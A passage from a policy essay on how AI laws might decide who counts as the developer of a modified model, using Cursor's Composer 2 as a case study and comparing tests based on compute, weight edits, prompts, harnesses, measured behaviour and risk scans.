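Control of the weights also points to Cursor as the developer, if control means the power to change or withdraw the model, since Moonshot can do neither to Composer. Possession of the weights is a less reliable guide. During reinforcement learning, Fireworks ran the copies of the model that attempted the tasks and downloaded new weights after every training step, but it didn't decide what the model should learn.

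Cursor says it continues to train Composer on its users' reactions and releases improved versions several times a day. Only Cursor can test each version before customers receive it. A law that required developer status to be decided again after every change would also be impractical in this case.

A test based on benchmark results gives less consistent answers. The technical report compares Composer 2 with its base, Kimi K2.5, on three coding benchmarks. For two of them, it gives both Kimi K2.5's score in Cursor's harness and the score Moonshot had reported.

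| Benchmark | Kimi K2.5 in Cursor's harness | Kimi K2.5 as Moonshot reported it | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | – | 61.3 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 |

If a law treated a company that modified a model as its developer once it raised the model's score by ten points, Cursor would qualify on CursorBench and Terminal-Bench. It would not qualify on SWE-bench Multilingual, where the gain was 8.6 or 0.7 points, depending on which score is used for the base model.

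CursorBench is also Cursor's own test, drawn from its engineers' work. When the company made the tasks harder, Composer 2's score fell to 52.2, though the model had not changed. Cursor later disclosed that it had accidentally included an old copy of its codebase in Grok 4.5's training, which gave that model an advantage on the test. A legal threshold would need a fixed version of an independent benchmark. Even then, a coding score would not show whether the new training had made the model more willing to help with a cyberattack.

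| Test applied to Composer 2 | Finding | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Brand at launch | Only Cursor's name appeared | Cursor |
| EU one-third indicator | Cursor used nine times that amount | Cursor |
| EU rules, if Composer is too narrow to be general-purpose | Only Kimi K2.5 is a general-purpose model | Moonshot |
| California's compute threshold | The total is about a quarter of 10^26 | Nobody |
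| Power to change or withdraw the model | Cursor has it | Cursor |
| Possession of the weights | Cursor and Fireworks both held copies | Cursor and Fireworks |
| Ten-point gain on CursorBench | 25.3 points | Cursor |
| Ten-point gain on SWE-bench Multilingual | 0.7 or 8.6 points | Moonshot |

Most of the tests point to Cursor because it changed the model so extensively. They would probably disagree more often about a lighter modification.

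### Relying on the company's figures

Outsiders established where Composer 2 came from, but they could not measure how much training Cursor had added. A matching tokenizer is evidence of a shared origin but doesn't reveal Cursor's share of the compute, since it would also match if that share were 5%. The formula that works for Kimi can't be used to calculate Cursor's share because, as *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* notes, the company has not disclosed its additional training data. Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) adds that Composer 2.5 was released without a system card, the document in which developers usually describe a model's testing, and without public access for other companies' software.

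Robinson estimated that Cursor accounted for about 75% of the total compute. Cursor reaches the EU indicator once its share exceeds 25%, so the estimate could be quite inaccurate without changing the main result. The presumption of systemic risk is more sensitive to the estimate, because if the base model took 6 × 10^24 operations, the total passes 10^25 only once Cursor's share exceeds 40%.

Cursor had a commercial reason to emphasize its own work, since critics were accusing it of passing off someone else's model. VentureBeat suggests that Cursor had kept quiet about Kimi because investors valued it as an AI research company and some customers worry about Chinese technology. Neither motive involves avoiding AI law, and claiming three quarters of the compute made Cursor look more like a provider. A company trying to stay below the one-third figure would have reason to understate its own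 share. The Commission can request the records needed to check such a claim, but customers and competitors can't.

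## Changing what an AI system can do without editing its weights

Cursor updated every weight in Kimi K2.5, so a law that treated anyone who edits a model's weights as its developer would have covered Cursor. Such a law would rest on the assumption that editing weights changes a product in ways that prompts, settings and surrounding software can't. Algebra disproves that assumption for two techniques, and experiments from 2025 and 2026 cast doubt on it for several others.

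### The same output from different files

Much of a language model's work consists of multiplying a list of numbers, *x*, by a grid of weights, *W*. An adapter usually adds two much smaller grids, *A* and *B*, which a developer trains while leaving *W* alone. The developer can then add the product *BA* to the original weights and save the result as a new model. Alternatively, the developer can keep *A* and *B* in a separate file and have software add their contribution each time the model runs. The output is the same either way:

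(*W* + *BA*)*x* = *Wx* + *B*(*Ax*).

Suppose *W* has the rows (2, 0) and (1, 3), *x* is (1, 2), *A* is the single row (1, 1), and *B* is the single column (1, 2). If the adapter is kept in a separate file, *Wx* is (2, 7) and *Ax* is 3, so the adapter adds 3*B*, or (3, 6), and the total is (5, 13). Merging the adapter into *W* gives a grid with the rows (3, 1) and (3, 5), which also turns *x* into (5, 13). On a real computer, rounding may make the two results differ slightly.

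Developers use adapters for their small size. A 4,096-by-4,096 grid has about 16.8 million weights, while an adapter with 16 rows in *A* and 16 columns in *B* adds 131,072, or 0.8% as many.

A second equivalence involves the bias, a fixed list of numbers that many layers add to their output. If software adds another fixed list, *v*, after the layer has done its work, the result is

(*Wx* + *b*) + *v* = *Wx* + (*b* + *v*).

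Adding *v* while the model runs therefore has the same effect as editing the bias *b* in the model file. (A layer without a bias can store *v* as a new one.) The two are equivalent only if *v* is the same for every input, because no single edit to the bias can reproduce the effect of software that chooses a different *v* for each request.

A statute that applies only to people who "change" a model's weights would cover a company that merges its adapter into them but might miss one that keeps its adapter in a separate file. Legislators can fix this by also covering trained numbers added to the model's calculations, wherever they are stored. Sun and colleagues' definition of a model already covers adapters because it includes every component made of trained parameters. It is less clear whether the definition covers *v*, since an engineer can calculate *v* without any training by averaging a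 layer's outputs.

The same definition leaves out prompts, even though an engineer can use a long automated search to find a good one. No simple equation turns a written prompt into a weight edit, so researchers have to compare prompts and training by experiment.

### Prompts compared with training

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, compared an automated search for better prompts with training by reinforcement learning. Their method, also called GEPA, repeats four steps:

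1. It runs the system on a few practice tasks and records the reasoning, the tool results and any error messages.
2. A language model reads these records along with the scores and rewrites the prompt.
3. GEPA tries the new prompt on the same tasks and keeps it if the score improves.
4. It chooses the next prompt to revise from those that did best on at least one validation task, so that the search does not get stuck on one early success.

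The researchers applied reinforcement learning and GEPA to Qwen3 8B, a small open model, on six benchmarks. Reinforcement learning used 24,000 attempts per benchmark, while GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051.

| Benchmark | Original prompt | Reinforcement learning | GEPA prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
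| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| PUPA (delegating tasks without revealing private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| LiveBench-Math (mathematics) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 |

The reinforcement learning run trained an adapter, so by the algebra above it was equivalent to changing the model's weights. Agrawal and colleagues also trained the full set of weights and reported a similar result.

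Some of GEPA's advantage comes from how sparse the original prompts were. One step of the HotpotQA system has to search for documents that an earlier search missed, but its original prompt only named the inputs and asked for a query. GEPA's version explained what the step was for and suggested looking for related subjects mentioned in the first documents. A competent engineer might have written some of this from the start. Training did better than GEPA on AIME-2025, where explaining the task probably helps less. Its lead was six points, or about two problems on the 30-problem exam.

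In *Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Cai, Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a team mostly from the Chinese company Tencent had a model write its own lessons, without changing any weights. The model attempted each of 100 practice problems five times. It compared the successful attempts with the failures, wrote down what had made the difference, and added to or revised a list of lessons. After three rounds, the researchers put the list into the prompt for new problems.

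With DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, a model with 671 billion parameters, this raised the score on AIME 2025 from 67.9% to 73.3% and cost about $18. The practice was necessary, since lessons that the model wrote without it did not improve the score. The researchers compare this result with smaller models whose training cost $10,000 or more and which scored lower. But DeepSeek's model had already beaten those models before it received any lessons. When models are closer in size, training does much better:

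| Model | Method | Approximate cost | AIME 2025 before | AIME 2025 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Training (ReTool) | $10,000 | 23.1% | 49.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Training (AFM) | $10,000 | 23.1% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | Written lessons | $4 | 19.5% | 25.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Written lessons | $3 | 9.6% | 11.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus (671B) | Written lessons | $18 | 67.9% | 73.3% |

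Written lessons added about six points to the score of a model with 32 billion parameters, while training added 26 or more to that of another model the same size. On a web-searching test with 51 tasks, the lessons lowered the score of a third model of that size, QwQ-32B, from 27.5% to 25.5%, a difference of only one task. Cai and colleagues suggest that a model must already be good at reasoning and using tools to benefit from the lessons.

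A company that only wants a better product may do better to rent a stronger model than to use either method. Nobody would call it a developer for switching suppliers, although the switch may change what its product can do more than months of training the old model would have.

Written lessons also have a running cost. The researchers estimate about $0.02 per problem for the large model with its lessons, against $0.005 for a trained model with 32 billion parameters. If the trained model cost $10,000 to make and the lessons cost $18, the trained model becomes cheaper overall after about 665,000 problems. This assumes the company keeps its servers busy, because it pays for them even when they are idle. A business with few customers therefore has good reason to use prompts whatever the law says, while one with many has good reason to train a model.

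### Settings and harnesses

Changing a setting can sometimes improve a model's performance about as much as editing its weights. In 2026 GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, changed about 130,000 weights (0.016%) in the small model Qwen3.5-0.8B and raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) explains that the original model had repeated itself until it ran out of space on 93% of the problems. The edit reduced that to 33.1%. But when someone reran the unedited model with its long "thinking" mode off, which is the default, it scored between 44% and 52%. Astra's edits added less than one point on a Google model that rarely repeats itself.

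Under a test based on changed weights, the person who made the edit is a developer and the person who used the default setting is not, even though both ended up with a model that solves about half of the problems.

The differences can be larger when the harness changes. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. Its scores reflect how few actions a model needs compared with people. In July 2026 OpenAI investigated why its GPT-5.6 Sol model was doing so badly. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also deleted the oldest messages once the record grew too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning, and summarizing old messages instead of deleting them, raised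 the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the text the model produced to a sixth.

ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, now reports results with two harnesses. The standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses the model company's own features for keeping reasoning and summarizing long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter.

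The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% with the standard harness, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). With the adapter, it became the first model to reach 100%, the score that ARC Prize's *Results* lists for November 2026. The weights were the same in both tests. A law that treated anyone who raised a model's score by ten points as its developer would therefore cover ARC Prize because it ran a test.

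That would be a strange result, because the adapter did not teach the model anything. OpenAI trains its models to use their earlier reasoning and provides the same features in ChatGPT. The standard harness left out something the model normally has, so most of the 30-point difference comes from ability that OpenAI had already built. Any test of what a modifier has added must therefore specify a starting point. A company that only follows OpenAI's advice to customers appears to have made a large improvement over the standard harness, but it has made none over OpenAI's recommended settings.

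The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, who created the benchmark, accepts testing companies' models with different settings, even though this may make comparisons less fair, as long as the settings and costs are clear. A legal definition has to settle on one score, whereas a researcher can publish two and explain each.

A harness can also come from a company that did not help train the model. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes one built around Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The harness saves each game position to a file and logs past moves. The model can search the log, write and run small programs, and check its plans before acting. It wrote 734 programs across 25 games. Opus 5 had scored 30.16% in ARC Prize's own test.

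The two scores are not directly comparable because Strands Agents was reporting on its own product and appears to have used the public games, while ARC Prize's score comes from a partly private set. Tools for writing and running programs also change what the test measures. Even so, the harness seems to have made a large difference, and a definition of "developer" based on weights would not count the people who built it.

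### More computation for each answer

When a user lets a model try a task several times, the extra computation can replace some training. Suppose a model solves one problem in ten. If the attempts are independent and someone can recognize a correct answer, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.1)^*k*.

A model that has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt has about a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts. A company could therefore spend money on training that raises the success rate from 10% to 65%, or run the original model ten times on each problem.

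The calculation overstates the benefit of repeated attempts, since a model often makes the same mistake again and can't solve some problems however many times it tries. Someone must also be able to pick out the correct answer, which is easy when a program either runs or fails, and much harder for legal advice.

Agrawal and colleagues tried a related approach on a task where a computer can check the results. They asked GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, to write programs for a new type of AMD chip, and measured how much of the chip's parallel hardware each program used. With up to ten attempts and an error report after each, the average was 4.25%. Adding passages from technical manuals raised it to 16.33%. When GEPA searched for better prompts while working on the same programs, the average reached 30.52% without the manuals. The researchers call these results preliminary. A single prompt from that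 search reached 26.85%, so the company could pay for the search once and keep most of the improvement by reusing that prompt.

Users of many models can also choose how long the model reasons before it answers. With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2% on ARC-AGI-3 with reasoning off, only 17.5% on the "low" setting, 54.8% on "high" and 62.7% on the maximum. With the adapter, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% on every setting. Extra reasoning seems to have partly compensated for the standard harness, which kept discarding the model's earlier work.

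More reasoning did not always cost more. The standard test cost $49,791 with reasoning switched off but $26,098 on the maximum setting. An elaborate harness can still be expensive. In 2025 ARC Prize reported that a system built by Poetiq around Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 54% on an earlier benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, at $30 per task. The best commercial model without such a system, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6% at $2.20 per task.

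Training thresholds exclude all of this computation. A law could include it, but then a customer's choice of "maximum" from a menu would count toward making that customer a developer.

### Why a law might still use the weights

People who change a model's weights usually know it, because they have run a training job or edited a file. They can check with a checksum, a short code that will almost certainly change if any part of the file does. They will find it much harder to tell whether they have made the model significantly more capable. With the same weights, GPT-6 Astra scored from 17.5% to 99.9%, depending on the harness and the reasoning setting. A small company can't be expected to predict which score a regulator would use.

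A change to the weights also stays with the model when someone copies it. If a company publishes an edited model and 10,000 people download it, none of them can tell what the edit does by looking at the weights, so it makes sense for the company to test the model once for everyone. A prompt normally stays in the product it was written for, and anyone who receives a copy can read it.

Training may also have side effects. Cai and colleagues report that an ordinary version of Qwen2.5-32B scored 31.9% on a web-searching test, while a version that other researchers had trained for mathematics scored 18.3%. A company that trains a model for one purpose may not notice changes in its other abilities. If the company uses a prompt instead, it can restore the original behaviour by removing the prompt.

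A prompt or a harness may spread further than a weight edit, even though it doesn't travel inside the model file. The prompts that GEPA found for Qwen3 8B also raised the average score of a different model, GPT-4.1 Mini, from 53.0% to 62.0%. An adapter can't normally move between models, because its grids fit only the model it was trained for. Strands Agents has published the code of its harness, so anyone can combine it with another model.

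The number of people involved may be the strongest reason to define developers by whether they change the weights. Williams and colleagues warn that one set of duties is unlikely to suit all downstream developers, and that regulation can be disproportionately expensive for small companies. A definition that included prompts would make this problem much bigger, because every user writes them. Most prompts have little lasting effect, but users would have to find that out before they knew whether the law covered them. If 10 million people each spent an hour checking, most of them would learn that they had no duties.

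These arguments support duties that concern the model file, such as documenting an edit or testing a model before publishing it. They are less convincing as a reason to ignore harnesses altogether. The builder of a popular harness may be a company with a large engineering team that sells one product to thousands of customers. Such a company can test its product, and there are far fewer such companies than people who write prompts.

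European law already uses this distinction to some extent. The hiring firm that relied on prompts and a database is still the provider of a high-risk system, even though it has not modified a model. But the builder of a harness for general programming or puzzle-solving may have no comparable duties, because the harness is not hiring software, even if it makes the model much more capable.

A test based only on whether the weights had changed would also cover many harmless changes. Whoever made the edit to Qwen3.5-0.8B would count as a developer for correcting a fault in a very small model. A legislature could exclude small models or small amounts of training, but the test would then need a threshold and would be less simple.

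### Models that learn while people use them

Defining developers as those who change a model's weights excludes ordinary users only if using a model leaves its weights unchanged. Under continual learning, a model would keep updating its weights from the information it encounters in use. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, noted that no company had yet released a general-purpose model that learned from everyday use as people do. Some products came close. Cursor was updating its Tab model several times a day, and other companies offered memory features that carried information about a user into later conversations.

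Memory features usually store text and add it to later prompts, so a rule that covers only changes to a model's weights does not regulate them. Training the model on the same information would be regulated, even if the customer noticed no difference.

Wilf-Townsend gives the example of a developer that has taken effective steps to prevent racial discrimination by its model. A software company retrains the model for the insurance industry. An insurance agent then uses the product for some time and unintentionally causes it to start discriminating against clients. The agent probably can't test the model and may not know that it has changed. The original developer has the expertise but did not cause the problem. The software company knows the industry and sold a product that could change in this way.

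A law that applied to anyone whose actions changed the weights might treat the agent as the developer. A compute threshold would avoid that. To reach the EU's one-third indicator, someone would have to train the model from the earlier example, which has 10 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, on about 670 billion more tokens. An agent who supplied 10,000 tokens a day would need more than 180,000 years. A service that trained one shared model on the data of a million such users would reach that total in 67 days, and the company running it would be a more sensible choice of developer.

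If every user has a separate copy, no copy may reach the threshold, although some could become dangerous. Testing the model before release would not reveal what it learned afterwards. Wilf-Townsend suggests regulators may want to monitor individual copies, or to control how developers allow their models to change. Monitoring each copy could expose a great deal about the person using it. Rules on the learning process would instead apply to the company that designed it. They resemble the AI Act's treatment of high-risk systems, where a change the provider planned in the initial assessment is not a substantial modification.

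Rules of this kind work best when the company also hosts the copies, because it can then test them, limit what they learn from, and restore an earlier version. If the model runs and learns on the user's computer, the company may be unable to do any of this after the download. The user could delete the file or restore a backup, but would first have to notice that something was wrong.

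## Proposed tests based on measured behaviour and risk

A regulator can judge a change to a model by its effect only if it can measure that effect, whether the change comes from ordinary use or a deliberate edit. In 2025 researchers proposed comparing a model's abilities before and after a modification, scanning the modification for new risks, and asking whether the modifier knew that the change weakened the model's safeguards. These tests follow risk more closely than a count of operations does, but they require more resources to apply.

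### Measuring how far a model has moved

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, published an external study of when a modified model should count as a new one. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) recommend comparing how the model behaves before and after the change. They would apply the same comparison to a provider's own new versions, which the Commission's significant-change test leaves out, and to models that keep learning while in use.

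One proposed measure is a capability profile, which scores a model on four broad cognitive abilities. Testers rate how demanding each question is, then look at the share of questions the model answers correctly at each level. Each score shows how hard a task the model can manage in that area. A companion study uses the same profiles to decide whether a model is general-purpose, so one set of tests could serve that purpose too.

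There are several ways to turn two profiles into a single number. The L1 distance adds up the changes in all the abilities, whether they are gains or losses. If *o* is the original model's level and *m* is the modified model's, then for *n* abilities

L1 = |*o*₁ − *m*₁| + |*o*₂ − *m*₂| + … + |*o*ₙ − *m*ₙ|.

The L∞ distance is the largest of those changes. In the hypothetical example below, a company edits a model twice, and the law treats any model with an L1 distance above 1.0 as new.

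| Version | Reading | Reasoning | Arithmetic | Planning | L1 from original | L∞ from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | – | – |
| After the first edit | 3.4 | 2.3 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| After the second edit | 3.4 | 2.3 | 4.4 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 0.4 |

Each edit moves the model by an L1 distance of 0.7, so neither would cross the threshold alone, but the finished model is 1.4 away from the original. L∞ stays at 0.4 because no single ability has changed by more than that. L∞ would suit a regulator worried about a sudden jump in one ability, but it would miss this series of edits. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore prefer L1.

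The steps add up to the finished model's distance from the original only if no edit reverses an earlier one. If the second edit had undone the first, the steps would still total 1.4, but the finished model would be identical to the original. Records of each step therefore give the greatest possible distance, and someone has to test the finished model to find the actual distance.

As with the one-third rule, the result depends on which version is used as the starting point. If two firms made one edit each and compared their work only with the version they had received, both would report 0.7. To detect a chain of small changes, the law would have to require a comparison with the first model in the chain, much as courts consider a whole plan under the step transaction doctrine. The second firm would then become a provider even though it had done no more than the first.

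A profile of four broad abilities can miss a large change in a narrow one. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept this because the AI Act defines general-purpose models by their range. But under this test, Composer 2, which became much better at coding, might still count as the same model as Kimi K2.5 if its broader abilities had barely changed.

The omission of safeguards is more serious. Training a model to stop refusing requests about chemical weapons may leave its abilities, and so its profile, almost unchanged. The study suggests adding a "propensity profile" of what a model tends to do, but leaves the details to future work. L1 also counts losses in ability as much as gains, so a company that compresses a model to run on cheaper hardware could become the provider of a new model because the compression reduced its abilities.

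### Comparing answers one by one

Two models can get the same share of questions right while making different mistakes. Chance Adjusted Probability Agreement (CAPA), which Goel and colleagues introduced in 2025, detects such differences by comparing the probabilities that two models give to each option in a multiple-choice question:

CAPA = (*A* − *E*) ÷ (1 − *E*).

*A* is the agreement that testers observe. For each question, they multiply the two models' probabilities for each option and add up the results, then average these totals over all the questions. *E* is the agreement they would expect from two unrelated models of the same accuracy:

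*E* = *p* × *q* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *q*) × *w*.

Here *p* and *q* are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct answer, and *w* is the average of 1 ÷ (number of options − 1). CAPA is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and −1 for perfect disagreement.

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly and choose the same option 90% of the time, always with complete confidence. *E* is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × ⅓, or about 0.653, and CAPA is about 0.71. If each model were right half the time, the same 90% agreement would give a CAPA of 0.85, because less accurate models agree less often by chance.

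The formula gives odd results when a model is unsure. A model that always assigns a 70% probability to the right answer and 10% to each of three wrong ones scores 0 when compared with itself. Testers would therefore need to compare the original model with itself first and use that score as the baseline for judging the modified model. They could avoid the problem by recording only the option each model chooses, but Goel and colleagues found that this version is less informative about how models behave in practice.

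CAPA and the capability profile can also give different results. If a modified model answers easy questions as before but starts to solve harder ones, its profile may change a lot and its CAPA score only a little. Replacing one set of mistakes with another may change the CAPA score much more than the profile. CAPA depends heavily on which questions testers choose, which makes it useful for examining a single field such as biology. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the profile for general-purpose models because CAPA would need impractically many benchmarks to represent everything such models do.

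### Proxies, system changes and the missing threshold

Testing two models takes effort, so the study also considers estimating the change from how the company made it. Possible proxies include the money, compute and data the company used, and how many weights it changed. The Commission's one-third indicator is one such proxy, but none suits every technique. Quantization, for example, stores each weight with less precision. It uses no training data, and the study does not consider compute a meaningful measure of it either.

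To check a proxy, a regulator would apply one technique to several models in varying amounts and measure how much each model's behaviour changed. For quantization, it might store the weights with 8, 6 and 4 bits. If the proxy predicted the change in behaviour well enough, the regulator could convert a limit on behaviour into a limit on the proxy. It would have to repeat this for each popular technique. It would also have to separate gains in skills from losses, because adding skills to a model is much harder than removing them.

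The study counts only changes to the model itself. It treats better prompts, tools, harnesses and repeated attempts as part of the surrounding system, even if they improve the results, and does the same with memory features that only change the model's input. It also puts steering, in which software adjusts a layer's output, in this group, although steering can be equivalent to editing a bias in the model file. A test meant to measure behaviour therefore depends on form again, because it can classify two equivalent changes differently. The study leaves policymakers to decide how much of the surrounding system to include.

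They also decline to set a threshold for L1 or CAPA, because they consider that a policy choice and had no data on how many models each possible threshold would cover. Until a regulator chooses one, a company can measure that its model has changed by 0.7 but cannot tell whether this makes it a provider.

### A compute threshold joined to a risk scan

Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, would keep the one-third figure and add a check on risk. They reject a test based on compute alone because even a little fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour in significant and unexpected ways. But they also reject a presumption that every fine-tuned model is substantially different until full testing shows otherwise, because many modifiers could not carry out the tests. Their "compute and consequence scanning" test works as follows:

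1. The company estimates the compute it used. If this exceeds a third of the original model's training compute, the company is a provider unless it produces extensive evidence that the change was not substantial.
2. Whatever the compute figure, the company works out whom the change could affect and what could go wrong. It ranks each possible failure by how severe it would be, how often it might occur and how easily someone would detect it.
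3. If the scan reveals a major new or increased risk, the company is a provider even if it used very little compute.
4. The type of risk determines the duties. A significant change in any risk relevant to the AI Act brings the basic duties for general-purpose models, and a change in systemic risk also brings the heavier ones.

The ranking method comes from engineering, where analysts often score severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the scores. Hacker and Holweg do not say what score would make a risk "major", but they work through many cases.

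| Modification | New model provider? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting a model to an ordinary company archive | No | It adds no significant risk |
| Connecting it to a nuclear oversight agency's documents | Possibly | The documents could contribute to a catastrophe |
| Connecting it to outdated manuals for heavy machinery | No | Workers could die, but tests of the model would not reveal that the manuals were out of date |
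| Fine-tuning it on news reports about named people | Yes | It may falsely accuse someone of a crime |
| Training a chatbot with human feedback that omits psychological warning signs | Usually | It may give harmful advice to a suicidal user |
| Editing weights to remove refusals | Yes | It weakens safeguards, however little compute it takes |

The case of the outdated manuals shows that a serious risk does not always justify imposing a model provider's duties. Hacker and Holweg would leave this case to liability law, because the fault is in the database and those duties would do little to correct it.

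The two hiring firms could still be classified differently, even though their products rank every applicant identically. Hacker and Holweg expect someone who configures a chatbot to rank job applicants to be the provider of a high-risk system, but probably not of a model. The firm that fine-tuned its model on past hiring decisions could also become a model provider if those decisions were biased.

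The scan also works poorly for the unexpected changes that led Hacker and Holweg to reject a pure compute test. A company can list predictable problems, such as biased answers from biased data, but not failures that nobody expects. Finding those requires testing, which Hacker and Holweg call for after reinforcement learning but not after every small change. They would also let a company offset an increase in one risk with reductions in several others, if those others matter most for the product's purpose. A company and a regulator could easily disagree about that balance.

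### Substantial modification in product liability

Hacker and Holweg would use the same test to help decide who pays for harm. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies from 9 December 2026 and expressly covers software, including AI. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not careless. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then makes it available on the market also counts as a manufacturer.

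The directive covers death, personal injury, damage to consumers' property and loss of their data. It does not cover discrimination, so a rejected job applicant could not use it against either hiring firm and would have to rely on national law.

Where product safety law defines a substantial modification, the directive adopts that definition. Hacker and Holweg argue that the AI Act should supply the definition for AI, so that every new provider is also a new manufacturer. In practice the two roles might not match, because the AI Act defines the term only for AI systems and the directive has a fallback for products without a threshold in safety law. To be substantial under the fallback, a change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and create or increase a hazard. A firm that removed a model's refusals with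 very little compute might therefore become a manufacturer even if the Commission did not treat it as a provider.

A new manufacturer is not liable for defects unrelated to its modification. To find the cause of a defect, Hacker and Holweg would run the same tests on the original and modified models. Suppose a repair chatbot gives dangerous advice about gas boilers. The original model's provider is responsible if that model often gives the same advice, and the modifier is responsible if only the modified model does. Both may be liable if the modification made an existing fault worse.

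This comparison is easier after an accident than before release, because investigators know which harmful answer to look for, while a company testing its own model has to search for harms nobody has seen.

### Asking what the modifier knew

Williams and colleagues would apply direct duties to fewer modifiers. They recommend starting with voluntary guidance and requiring original developers to consider how others might change their models. They say governments should then monitor whether modified models cause harm. Verified cases of such harm were still surprisingly scarce when they wrote in early 2025, but they expected some modifiers to eventually need duties of their own.

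They consider more than a dozen criteria for choosing these modifiers. Ideally a criterion would be a good guide to risk, easy to measure, hard to game and not too broad, but all of them have faults.

| Criterion | Merit | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| The modifier's revenue or staff | Easy to measure and covers those with the most resources | A poor guide to risk |
| Control over the weights | Covers those better able to reduce risk | May seem unfair to open models and misses changes made through a hosted service |
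| Compute used for the change | Easy to measure | Misses cheap changes, and a company can stop just below the line |
| Changes to safety features | A fairly good guide to some risks | Ignores how large the change is |
| Fine-tuning on data about chemical, biological or nuclear weapons | Covers training that is more likely to be dangerous | Such data is hard to separate from general science |
| Improvement in capabilities | Probably a good guide to some risks | Requires an evaluation after the change |
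| Higher running costs | Probably a good guide to some risks | Applies only to some techniques, and only after the change |

Another candidate is compute-equivalent gain, the additional training compute that the original model would have needed to improve as much as the modification improved it. Williams and colleagues cite research by Davidson and colleagues, who found that most of the techniques they studied improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and many by more than a twentyfold increase would. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Compute-equivalent gain measures fine-tuning and harnesses on the same scale, which a plain compute threshold can't do, but it is difficult to measure and interpret.

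Williams and colleagues combine several criteria in three questions:

1. Does the law already regulate the original model?
2. Did the modifier significantly alter its safeguards, either intentionally or knowingly?
3. If not, does the modifier have other reasons to believe that the change could have created an unacceptable risk?

A modifier would have duties if the answers to the first question and at least one of the others were yes. It would have to register with a regulator and show either that the risk was still acceptable or that it had taken effective measures, such as adding safeguards or restricting who could use the model. For the third question, warning signs include advice from the original developer, much greater ability at tasks in high-risk fields, and heavy use of compute. The suggested starting figure for compute is high, such as 10% of the threshold for original developers,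 which would be 10^24 operations if that threshold were 10^25.

Fine-tuning and harnesses can both meet these conditions, so the two hiring firms would get the same answer. But the second question depends on what a modifier knows, and fine-tuning can weaken safeguards by accident. Williams and colleagues cite experiments in which training on harmless, widely used datasets had this effect. A firm that never tested its model would not have altered the safeguards "knowingly". The third question partly addresses this problem because the firm may still have had reason to suspect that something was wrong.

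### What it costs to find out

Pacchiardi and colleagues say only that measuring a change in behaviour may be "moderately burdensome". Testing a leading model can be expensive. ARC Prize's bills for testing GPT-6 Astra on a single benchmark came to tens of thousands of dollars. Small models cost far less to test, but a comparison requires testing both the original and the modified version.

Testing modified models could be very expensive in total because there are so many of them. Williams and colleagues report that the website Hugging Face already hosted over 900,000 models, many of which seemed to be modified versions of others. If the law required tests of 1% of them, at a hypothetical $20,000 each, the tests would cost $180 million. Aviation regulators require anyone who fits new wing tips to a certified aircraft to test how they affect the whole plane, but far fewer people modify aircraft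 than AI models. Testing also takes time. Cursor has released several versions of Composer in one day, so an evaluation that took a week could be out of date before it finished.

**Access to the original.** A firm that downloads a model can keep an unmodified copy for comparison. A firm that fine-tunes a model through a hosted service may not see the probabilities needed to calculate CAPA, and the owner may later withdraw the original. Hacker and Holweg propose a voluntary repository of original models, whose files range from gigabytes to terabytes. To encourage deposits, a new law could presume that a model was defective if its developer had not deposited a copy, unless the developer proved otherwise. Developers worried about trade secrets could give their evidence to a neutral third party.

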